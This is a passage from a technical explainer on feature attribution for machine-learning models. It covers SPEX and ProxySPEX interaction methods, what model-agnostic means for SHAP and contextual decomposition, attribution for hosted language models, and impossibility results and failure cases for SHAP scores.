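Switching one word at a time would take 500 repetitions for a text of 500 words. SPEX needs 50, because it chooses the sets of words to switch with an error-correcting code. Digital communication systems use such codes to recover a message when noise has corrupted part of it. Here the message is the list of words in the group, and the noise comes from all the smaller coefficients. With three independent collections of masks, the total is 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 model evaluations.

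Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding numbers in a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives R² for each explanation, which is the share of the variation in the model's output across random masks that the explanation reproduces.

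| Task and input size | Model evaluations | SPEX | Best method with one score per feature | All pairs (Faith-Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 22,000–28,000 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
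| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

Faith-Banzhaf is a relative of Faith-Shap that gives every coalition the same weight. It did about as well as SPEX where it could run, so the main advantage of SPEX is that it also works on long inputs. On the longest reviews, it used only about 82 Fourier terms on average. (It also scored a perfect 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but this means little, because its budget was larger than the number of coalitions for almost all of them.)

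SHAP's R² was −17 on the longest reviews, far worse than predicting the average output every time. The SHAP values could still be correct, because they divide up a single prediction, while the test measures how well the scores predict the output when about half the words are missing. People don't write texts with so many missing words, so scores with a high R² may still be a poor explanation of how the model processes ordinary text.

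### What the interactions reveal

For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". SPEX instead finds a positive interaction between them, which shows that the model responds to the double negative.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study why GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem incorrectly 92.1% of the time. In their version of this well-known ethical dilemma, the trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. They found that the combination of the two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

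They tested a similar explanation by changing the text for the smaller Llama model, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX attributed harmful effects to the final sentence, which says that pulling the lever might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a reason not to pull the lever and so should have helped. This result is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the Fourier fit, but most of the model's errors remained.

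On HotpotQA, SPEX's strongest interactions matched the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary more closely than Faith-Shap's and Faith-Banzhaf's did. But the annotators marked what a reader needs, which may differ from what the model used. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue that developers should test interpretation methods on at least dozens of diverse tasks, and they include SPEX among the methods that struggle to meet some of their criteria. Yu helped develop both SPEX and contextual decomposition.

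### Fewer evaluations with ProxySPEX

Evaluating a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of evaluations in *ProxySPEX* by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. For example, if a group of three words has a large coefficient, some of the pairs within it should too.

They checked this on film reviews and image captions. For each group of features with one of the largest coefficients SPEX had found, they removed one feature at a time and looked at whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time.

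ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because each further split along a branch can add a feature to a group. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n evaluations for n features. The largest budget is about 3,100 evaluations for 64 sentences and 37,000 for 512 words. The inputs were reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches.

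On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many evaluations as SPEX to reach the same R². It was only about three times as fast on the reviews and five times as fast on the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. Its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso with one score per feature. SPEX often did no better than the lasso at these budgets, so the results from its own tests depend on the larger budgets used there.

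Butler and colleagues also used each method to choose which features to remove from the model's input. Removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the lasso. In another test, they treated 96 attention heads from three layers of a Llama model as the features and removed some of them. The model answered more questions correctly when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep than when they used the lasso, but the test had only 111 questions, all on history.

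### When the assumptions fail

SPEX can fail if many coefficients are similar in size, because most of its sums then contain several large coefficients and the signs don't identify any single group.

This can happen even when the model follows a simple rule. Suppose a model answers a question only if ten particular sentences are all present. The rule is a single interaction among ten features, but describing it in Fourier terms takes 1,024 coefficients of equal size. Many of these coefficients involve more features than the limit of five used in the SPEX tests. Random masks would also rarely reveal the rule, since only about one in a thousand keeps all ten sentences.

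Whether interactions are sparse therefore depends on how we describe them. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier terms because describing interactions as sets of features that must all be present can amplify small errors in the model's outputs.

ProxySPEX can also perform poorly when two features matter only in combination. If neither changes the average output on its own, splitting on either one first doesn't improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten random groups of five features and no smaller interactions. This function is very sparse but not hierarchical, and the trees fitted it poorly.

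Users can detect some of these failures by measuring R² on new masks. On the longest DROP paragraphs, for example, SPEX left 45% of the variation unexplained. But users can't tell from R² whether the unexplained part comes from many small interactions, a few large ones the algorithm missed, or errors in the coefficients it found.

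## Which of these methods are model-agnostic, and under what assumptions?

"Model-agnostic" can mean that a method's definition covers any model, that we can compute its scores from the model's outputs alone, or that its scores are meaningful for any model and dataset. SHAP's definition covers any model with a numerical output, and Kernel SHAP needs only outputs from the model, but neither property guarantees meaningful scores. Contextual decomposition is not model-agnostic in any of these senses.

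Lundberg and Lee use the term for how an estimator works. They call Kernel SHAP and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method model-agnostic, and contrast them with faster methods for particular types of model, such as Deep SHAP. (They also list Low-Order SHAP among the model-specific methods. But it simply runs Kernel SHAP's regression on every coalition when there are few features, which works for any model.)

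| Method | Models it covers | What it needs from the model | What its scores depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values (the definition) | Any model with a numerical output | An output for every coalition | The value function and the data distribution |
| Kernel SHAP | Any model with a numerical output | Outputs for chosen inputs | The background rows and the coalitions it samples |
| Tree SHAP | Decision trees and their ensembles | Splits and leaf values | The background rows, or the share of training rows in each branch |
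| Deep SHAP | Neural networks with a rule for every component | Weights and activations | The reference inputs, and treating each component as linear |
| Contextual decomposition | LSTMs, and convolutional networks with adapted rules | Weights and internal states | The rules for biases, activations and mixed terms |
| CD-T | Transformers | Weights and internal states | The rules for biases and attention, and the reference set when a score starts from an attention head |

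Even Kernel SHAP needs data as well as the model, because its background rows come from a dataset. Somebody who can query the lender's model but has no data on other applicants can't compare an applicant with the typical one. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions.

### What Kernel SHAP still assumes

Kernel SHAP works for a tree ensemble, a neural network or a program that nobody can inspect, provided that:

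- the input has a fixed set of features that the user can switch on and off;
- the output is a number, such as a credit score or the log-odds of a class;
- the user has a rule for missing features, and the model gives sensible outputs for the inputs this rule creates;
- the background rows represent the comparison that the user wants to make;
- the user can run the model often enough for the scores to settle.

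Users often save queries by replacing missing features with their means, which assumes a linear model as well as independent features.

A model with one feature shows why linearity matters even when independence can't fail. Suppose f(x) = x², and x is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The output is always 1, so its mean is also 1, and averaging the outputs gives the feature a score of 1 − 1 = 0 for the input x = 1. Replacing x with its mean, 0, gives the feature a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1, although the output is the same for every input in the data.

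An all-zero baseline can make the scores depend on how a column is coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the gender column uses 0 for men, a man's gender gets a score of 0. If it uses 1 for men, and the model's coefficients change to keep all predictions the same, his gender gets a score of −10. Using the mean as the baseline gives the same score with either coding, but it compares him with a person who is half male and half female.

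### Why contextual decomposition is not model-agnostic

Murdoch and colleagues applied contextual decomposition to LSTMs without retraining or modifying them, but the method needs the model's weights, biases and state after every word. Someone who can only query a classifier therefore can't compute the decomposition. The method also doesn't apply to tree ensembles, because they have no hidden state to decompose.

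The method also needs a rule for every type of layer. The general principle Hsu and colleagues describe is to express the layer's output in terms of the relevant part and the remainder, then assign the terms that depend only on the relevant part to the new relevant part. The rules for successive layers can then be chained from input to output.

This principle doesn't fully determine how to handle biases, activation functions and attention, so researchers have proposed different rules for them. It also applies to the expression for a layer, not just the layer's outputs, so two expressions that define the same function can lead to different scores.

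### One function, two implementations

Implementation invariance requires that two models with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions. Kernel SHAP satisfies it, apart from sampling error, because it uses nothing about the model except its outputs.

Contextual decomposition can violate it, as a constructed illustration shows. One network multiplies its two inputs, as an LSTM's gates do:

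2 × 3 = 6

Another network computes the product from squares:

½ × [(2 + 3)² − 2² − 3²] = ½ × (25 − 4 − 9) = 6

The two networks agree for every pair of inputs, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

Suppose the user chooses the first input, 2, as the phrase. In the first network, the product rule gives only one term, which mixes the phrase with the other input. The whole 6 therefore goes to the remainder, and the phrase gets 0.

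In the second network, we can treat squaring as an activation function and average over the two orders of adding the inputs. Adding the phrase's 2 first changes the square by 4, and adding it after the 3 changes the square by 25 − 9 = 16, so the phrase's share of (2 + 3)² is 10. The phrase also accounts for all of the 2² term and none of the 3² term, which comes from the other input. The phrase therefore gets ½ × (10 − 4) = 3.

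| Score of the first input | Product | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value with a zero baseline | 3 | 3 |

This example extends the published method, since LSTMs don't square their inputs and Murdoch's averaging rule covers only tanh and the sigmoid. But every LSTM contains both kinds of step, products and activation functions, and the method treats mixed effects differently in each.

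Some versions of SHAP also depend on the implementation. Take the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and the reference input (0, 0). If a max-pooling unit computes it, Deep SHAP returns the exact Shapley values, 0.5 and 2.5. A network can also compute it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and Deep SHAP then returns 0 and 3. (This contradicts a statement by Sarpong and Commey that Deep SHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline.)

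Path-dependent Tree SHAP has the same problem. For the lender's tree, which splits on income first, it gave income +45 and debt −21. A tree that splits on debt first can give every applicant the same credit score, but its attributions would be +43 for income and −19 for debt if 10% of the training rows have an income of at most $55,000 and a debt above $15,000. Interventional Tree SHAP gives the same attributions for both trees.

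### When scores should depend on the internals

Whether this dependence is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan should get the same reasons if the lender replaces its program with an equivalent one. A developer who wants to edit or prune a network needs to know how that particular network computes its outputs. If two networks use different attention heads for the same task, a circuit-finding method should score those heads differently in each network.

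Internal scores can also reveal something a network has learned but doesn't show in its predictions. Saphra and Lopez found an example by isolating the opening symbol's contribution in an LSTM that had seemed to ignore it.

These are good reasons to want scores that reflect real differences in computation, but weaker reasons to accept the change from 0 to 3 in the example, which comes from the method's own rules for mixed effects.

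### Choosing the features in a prompt

Kernel SHAP is hard to apply to language models that generate text because a prompt has no fixed set of features, the output is text rather than a number, the same prompt can produce different answers, and each query takes time and often money.

The smallest possible features are tokens, the words or pieces of words into which the model splits its input. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP, which removes tokens from the prompt and measures how the response changes.

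Scores for tokens depend on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose the output rises by 12 if the prompt contains two particular words, and doesn't change if either is missing. With words as features, each gets 6. If the tokenizer splits one of the words into three tokens, and the output rises only when all four tokens are present, each token gets 3. The split word then gets a total of 9 and the other word gets 3.

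Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, divide the prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words instead. Their framework, MExGen, can score whole sentences first and then split only a few of them into smaller parts. The user can also exclude fixed parts of the prompt, such as the label "Context:". Larger units need fewer queries, but a sentence's score doesn't show which of its words mattered. A survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners found no significant preference between explanations that scored only sentences and those that also scored smaller parts.

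### Replacing parts of a prompt

Masking, deleting or substituting words has side effects that more samples don't always remove. For the review "plot is fun but confusing", Lu tested word rankings proposed by language researchers and chose one as the reference. Even as the number of random replacements grew, the Shapley scores put "plot" and "but" in misleading positions in most cases.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces each token with its nearest neighbours, the tokens with the most similar numerical representations. This makes the change to the prompt as small as possible, but it measures sensitivity to a change of wording rather than the effect of removing a word. In one of the paper's examples, a request for legal advice, the answer is sensitive to the person's name, which should be irrelevant. Replacing one name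 with another is a natural test for that problem, whereas deleting the name could change the answer for other reasons.

### Turning an answer into a number

If a model returns its token probabilities, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original answer as the value function:

v(S) = (1/ℓ) × Σ over the answer's tokens of log p(token | prompt with only the parts in S, earlier tokens of the answer)

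Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer. The scores then show which parts of the prompt made this particular answer likely.

If the model returns only text, MExGen generates a new answer for each altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original answer. It can convert both answers into lists of numbers with an embedding model and compare the lists. It can also use BERTScore, which compares the texts using a BERT model's internal representations.

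Similarity measures add a second model to the explanation. If that model rates "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is not safe" as similar, a sentence that reversed the answer could get a score near zero. Exact matching would instead count a harmless rewording as a change.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that rankings based on log-probabilities clearly differed from those based on text alone. In a summarization test, BERTScore came closest to log-probabilities. The researchers recommend using log-probabilities when available, but the practitioners they surveyed judged explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful. They acknowledge that the survey measures perceptions and not necessarily faithfulness.

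Even when a model chooses among only a few labels, there are several ways to define the number that is divided among the features. *TabSHAP* uses the similarity between the class probabilities for a coalition and those for the full input. A positive score therefore means that a feature brings the model closer to its original prediction, whichever class that is. In a loan model, for example, the score doesn't show whether the feature favours approval or refusal.

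*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) prompts four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to write down the probability of the positive class, then applies a permutation version of SHAP to that number. This method needs only the model's text output. But the written probability can differ from the probability that the model would choose that label, so the SHAP scores explain only the written number.

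### When the same prompt gives different answers

The Shapley formula assumes that each coalition of features has one value. Language models usually sample their tokens, so repeated queries with the same coalition can give different values. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the scores may then not add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none.

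With two features, v({1}) has a weight of +½ in the first feature's score and −½ in the second's, so the two terms normally cancel when the scores are added. If the program queries the model separately for each score and gets 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second, the total is off by ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1.

Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores the correct total. But the scores then explain only one random set of answers, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. They also consider averaging several answers per coalition, which makes the scores more stable but doesn't restore the total if the program draws new answers each time. Storing the averages would make the scores more stable and restore the total, but it would require several times as many answers from the model.

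Naudot and colleagues say that the version without storage still satisfies the null player axiom, but they apply the axiom only to features whose addition never changes the answers actually observed. A feature that the model ignores can therefore still get a nonzero score if the model's answers vary at random.

Rauba and colleagues account for the randomness by drawing several answers to the original prompt and several to a version with one token replaced. If answers from different sets are less similar than answers from the same set, the token probably made a difference, and a statistical test gives a p-value. The scores measure sensitivity and don't divide a prediction among the tokens. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the method and test their design choices, but they offer no benchmark comparison with other methods, which they consider unsuitable for this new task.

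### What hosted models return

Many users can access a language model only through a company's interface, which may return probabilities or only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe text-only access as common for large language models. Text-only access rules out contextual decomposition, Deep SHAP and value functions that need token probabilities.

A method based on the Shapley value can still require access to a model's internals. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values quickly by searching for similar stored pieces of text, but the search uses the language model's hidden states, so the method doesn't work with hosted models that return only text.

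Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, need only text, and no queries at all once training is complete. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a surrogate network to give genuine pairs a lower score, called the energy, than mismatched pairs. They then train another network, the interpreter, to pick out the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the response. Its training minimizes

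energy(selected sentences, chosen sentence) − energy(other sentences, chosen sentence) + a penalty for selecting many sentences

The interpreter can then explain a response in a single pass, but it must be trained separately for each target model. It returns a selection of sentences, without scores that add up to a prediction.

The method also can't establish whether the target model's response depended on a particular prompt sentence. A sentence may fit the response very well even if the model would have written the same response without it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, not causal, but suggest that these attributions can provide evidence of possible causal relationships. Users with access to the model can check the selected sentences by removing them and seeing whether the response changes.

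### What the queries cost

Naudot and colleagues tested their methods on OpenAI's hosted model gpt-4.1-mini, with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. For ten symptoms, the Shapley formula takes 10,240 calls to the model, or 1,024 if the program stores and reuses the answers. Leave-one-out takes 11. A compromise that varies three neighbouring symptoms at a time and keeps the others present takes about 64, but its scores don't generally add up to the right total, and two symptoms with the same role can get different scores.

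In the tests, the scores with stored answers agreed most consistently with those from the full calculation, while agreement for leave-one-out varied a lot. The full calculation used new random answers each time, so its scores were a noisy standard for comparison.

Longer prompts require methods that try far fewer coalitions. Kang and colleagues' SPEX uses 39,168 evaluations for a text of 500 words, which would cost about $390 at a hypothetical price of one cent per call. Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX would cost about a tenth as much. MExGen includes a version of LIME whose number of calls grows in proportion to the number of text units. At ten calls per unit, a prompt of 50 sentences would take 500 calls and cost $5. Drawing 20 answers for each altered prompt would multiply any of these costs by 20. Models that reason at length before answering also make each call more expensive.

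The simplest method is sometimes almost as good. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, and a larger area is better. Local Shapley varies only the units near the one it scores, and PartitionSHAP is the SHAP software's default method for text.

| Method | Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | News summaries, Flan-UL2 |
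|---|---|---|
| MExGen's version of LIME | 61.2 | 21.3 |
| Local Shapley | 59.9 | 21.2 |
| PartitionSHAP | 59.4 | 20.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 59.9 | 18.4 |

The interface used for Flan-UL2 didn't provide log-probabilities, so the numbers in its column measure changes in text similarity and aren't comparable with those in the other column. Leave-one-out matched Local Shapley on question answering with fewer queries, but it did worse than all the other methods on the summaries.

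## What can a user infer from attribution scores?

Suppose a model has a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Here are two possible models:

| | f = x | f = 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x** | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

An additive attribution must assign x the whole difference between the two outputs, which is 1 in both models. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

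### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects any class of models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network. They consider a user who knows a feature's score at one input and wants to know how the model behaves nearby. The user may want recourse, a change that would improve the outcome, and need to know whether to raise or lower the feature. Or the user may suspect that the model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, and want to know whether changing it affects the output.

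The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is additivity with the average output over the baseline as the base value. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy both conditions. (Conditional SHAP can break linearity when features are correlated, because it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. The argument below still works for it, since a feature that comes first in an order is compared with its overall average.)

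Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A single training row is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The proof changes the model only away from the input being explained. Suppose a model outputs x for values between 0.9 and 1.1, but as x falls from 0.9 to 0, its output rises in a straight line to 3. The score at x = 1, relative to a baseline of x = 0, is 1 − 3 = −2, although the output still increases with x near the input. By choosing a different output at 0, we can produce any score we like without changing the model near the input. The same method works with many features if the model depends on only one of them,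 because completeness and linearity then determine that feature's score.

To state the result exactly, suppose the user sees the score and has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". They can use any rule, including one that involves a coin. The rule's specificity is its lowest success rate over all the rising models in the class, and its sensitivity is its lowest success rate over all the falling ones. The main theorem is

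specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip (½ + ½) and always answering "rising" (1 + 0) both total 1, so no rule based on the score beats guessing.

These are worst-case rates. The theorem doesn't say that half of all SHAP scores mislead people in practice, only that a user who knows nothing else about the model has no guarantee of doing better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages, for the simple models f = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For example, let n = 2 and x = 1, and suppose that over the baseline x averages 0 and x² averages ¾. The sign of the score then disagrees with the slope whenever a lies between ½ and 4, which happens in 31% of draws. (Their general claim is that the error rate lies between 25% and 50%. It needs the baseline to average zero or something similar, a condition missing from the statement of the result, since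 other baselines can give lower rates.)

The theorem concerns what a user can't learn from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Summaries sometimes misstate this. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe the work as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

### How SHAP did on real networks

Trained networks might still be better behaved than the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They computed attribution scores for 20 test inputs per network, then moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed.

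For recourse, they checked whether the output rises with a feature that has a high score. For spurious features, they checked whether the output responds strongly to a feature whose score is far from zero. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images.

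The recourse test is so strict that it would count SHAP as wrong even for the lender's linear model. If the typical applicant earns $50,000, an applicant who earns $40,000 gets an income score of −20. A user who reads the sign as a direction would conclude that the applicant should earn less. But a user who knows both incomes can divide the score by the income difference, −$10,000, to get the correct slope of 2 points for every $1,000. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the simple reading because published applications use it, so their experiments are good evidence against that practice but weaker evidence about what a careful user could infer. The image tests have another weakness because they evaluated inferences about single pixels, while the SHAP software masked whole blocks.

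### Asking the model directly

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature and running the model again. For very small changes, the gradient is enough to determine whether the model responds to the feature, and they prove that it does this perfectly in a setting where SHAP and integrated gradients can fail. For larger changes, the user tries random values within the range of interest and concludes that the model responds to the feature as soon as one of them changes the output.

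This test never reports an effect that isn't there. To bound how often it misses a real effect, the user needs a limit on how steeply the output can change, since otherwise an effect could fall between two tries. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 from a change of up to 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each try has a 40% chance of finding it, so five tries succeed 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% success rate. By comparison, their SHAP scores for tables used 500 coalitions and 100 background rows, or 50,000 runs per input.

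The theorem leaves several uses of SHAP untouched. It doesn't apply to restricted classes such as linear models, where the score and the baseline together give the slope. It also assumes that the user sees the score at only one input. With a single feature and a fixed baseline, the scores at x = 1 and x = 1.1 differ by exactly as much as the outputs do, so a plot of scores over many inputs can show a shape that one score hides. (The user is then querying the model in a roundabout way, and interactions make such plots harder to read.)

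The theorem also doesn't cover questions about the baseline itself. In both opening models, a user can correctly read the score of 1 as the amount the output would fall if x went back to 0. Marginal SHAP did well in Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee's loan experiment, which tested a question of this kind by replacing features with their averages.

### When the decisive feature scores zero

Users also read scores as a ranking, with the most important feature at the top. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give cases where the ranking looks plainly wrong even though the scores are exact. One of them is a small regression tree with two binary features:

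| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is (1, 1). All four rows are equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional rules agree. The average output is 0.75 over all four rows, 1 over the rows where x₁ = 1, and 1.25 over the rows where x₂ = 1.

x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. But as long as x₁ stays at 1, x₂ makes no difference to the output. Nobody can change this prediction without changing x₁, the feature with a score of zero.

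Létoffé and colleagues don't blame the Shapley value for this. They blame the value function, and propose one that depends on whether a coalition guarantees the prediction:

v(S) = 1 if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise

Fixing x₁ guarantees the output and fixing x₂ doesn't, so x₁ now gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Under this rule, a feature provably scores zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

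For numerical outputs, the user has to decide how small a change still counts as "the same". (Létoffé and colleagues give a tolerance of 0.5 for this example, but their results require a smaller one. At exactly 0.5, the outputs 1 and 1.5 count as the same, fixing x₂ alone is also enough, and each feature gets ½.)

The repaired scores are never negative, so they don't tell the user which features raised the prediction and which lowered it. They are also harder to compute, even for some kinds of logical circuit on which ordinary SHAP values are fast to compute. Létoffé and colleagues offer a version that is easier to compute, which applies existing SHAP software to the yes-or-no question of whether the output is the same as for this input. They compared this version with ordinary SHAP on six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant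 one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version never did. The trees came from their own earlier collection of problem cases, so this result doesn't show how often the error happens elsewhere. They also acknowledge that the modified version has no guarantee.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the original scores are correct answers to a different question, namely why the output is 1 when the average is 0.75. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output, while learning that x₁ = 1 raises or lowers it depending on what we already know. This fits the view of SHAP's developers that the value function should depend on the user's question.

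The existing method can even give the answer that Létoffé and colleagues want, if the user picks the right baseline. With (0, 1) as the baseline, x₁ gets −0.5 and x₂ gets 0. But it is hard to know which baseline to pick, because Létoffé and colleagues also construct a similar example in which a single baseline that differs in both features gives the decisive feature a score of zero. The reply successfully defends the mathematics of SHAP, but a user still can't infer from a score of zero that a feature doesn't matter.

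### When a duplicate column changes the scores

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the conditional and marginal rules a "catch-22" because each has serious drawbacks. They add that scores under the conditional rule depend on how many columns carry the same information, a problem that better estimation can't solve.

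Suppose a model adds 12 points when A and B are both present and nothing otherwise. Each gets a score of 6. Now suppose the data also contain a column C that always equals B, so knowing either one is as good as knowing both. If the features are added one at a time, A gets the 12 points in the two-thirds of orders where it doesn't come first. B gets them only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B.

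| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the duplicate | 6 | 6 | |
| With the duplicate | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The predictions for realistic inputs haven't changed, but B has dropped from being tied for first place to a quarter of A's score, and B and C together now score less than B did alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can affect a fairness audit. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking column that matches it, two auditors who disagree about whether to include C will report different scores for the same system.

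Frye and colleagues proposed using only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, C gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider needing to know what causes what a serious limitation. They conclude that people should avoid Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

Kumar and colleagues report that others see this problem as a benefit. Adler and colleagues argued in 2018 that a feature's influence should include whatever other features reveal about it, since this helps to expose proxies for race or sex. But an auditor still wouldn't know how many copies of the same information to count, so the size of a score remains hard to interpret when features share information.

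### Rankings that change with retraining

Correlated features cause trouble of another kind when a developer retrains the model. If two columns carry nearly the same information, a training run can rely on either, and the choice may come down to the random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about global rankings, which order features by their average importance over a dataset. They list three desirable properties:

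- A faithful ranking agrees with the importance scores of the model it describes.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof relies on the assumption that for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of these two models.

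The theorem is correct, but it adds little to its assumption, since one list obviously can't match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues stress that a computer has checked 305 theorems and lemmas in their framework. This rules out errors in the derivations but not in the premises. Their formulas for how badly rankings diverge need further assumptions about boosted trees, which fit poorly. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that the favoured feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as the other, but in their simulations the ratio was 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6.

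The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. It also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Its most striking finding, that rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets, therefore needs confirmation by other researchers.

A developer who wants to know which features matter for a task should retrain the model several times and check whether the ranking holds. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the absolute SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that can't be separated. These averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce, but an applicant turned down by one particular model needs an explanation of that model. If a retrained model actually relies on debt instead of income, a faithful explanation should change.

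### When methods disagree about one prediction

Even for one model and one input, the ranking of features depends on the attribution method. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem.

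Using only SHAP doesn't avoid disagreement between scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing features. The researchers trained the same kind of network to predict the scores for every version, so that differences in the algorithms wouldn't affect the comparison. The versions fell into families with similar rankings, and a zero baseline agreed poorly with the versions that draw replacements from the data. No version was best on all the usual automatic measures. Versions that concentrated the credit on a few features tended to produce scores that changed more when the input changed slightly.

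Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, but users rarely see the choices behind the disagreement. Someone can try several methods and report only the most convenient result without stating anything false. Two methods that share a baseline can also agree with each other and both be misleading. A developer can even deliberately build a model whose attributions mislead users.

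### From the model to the world

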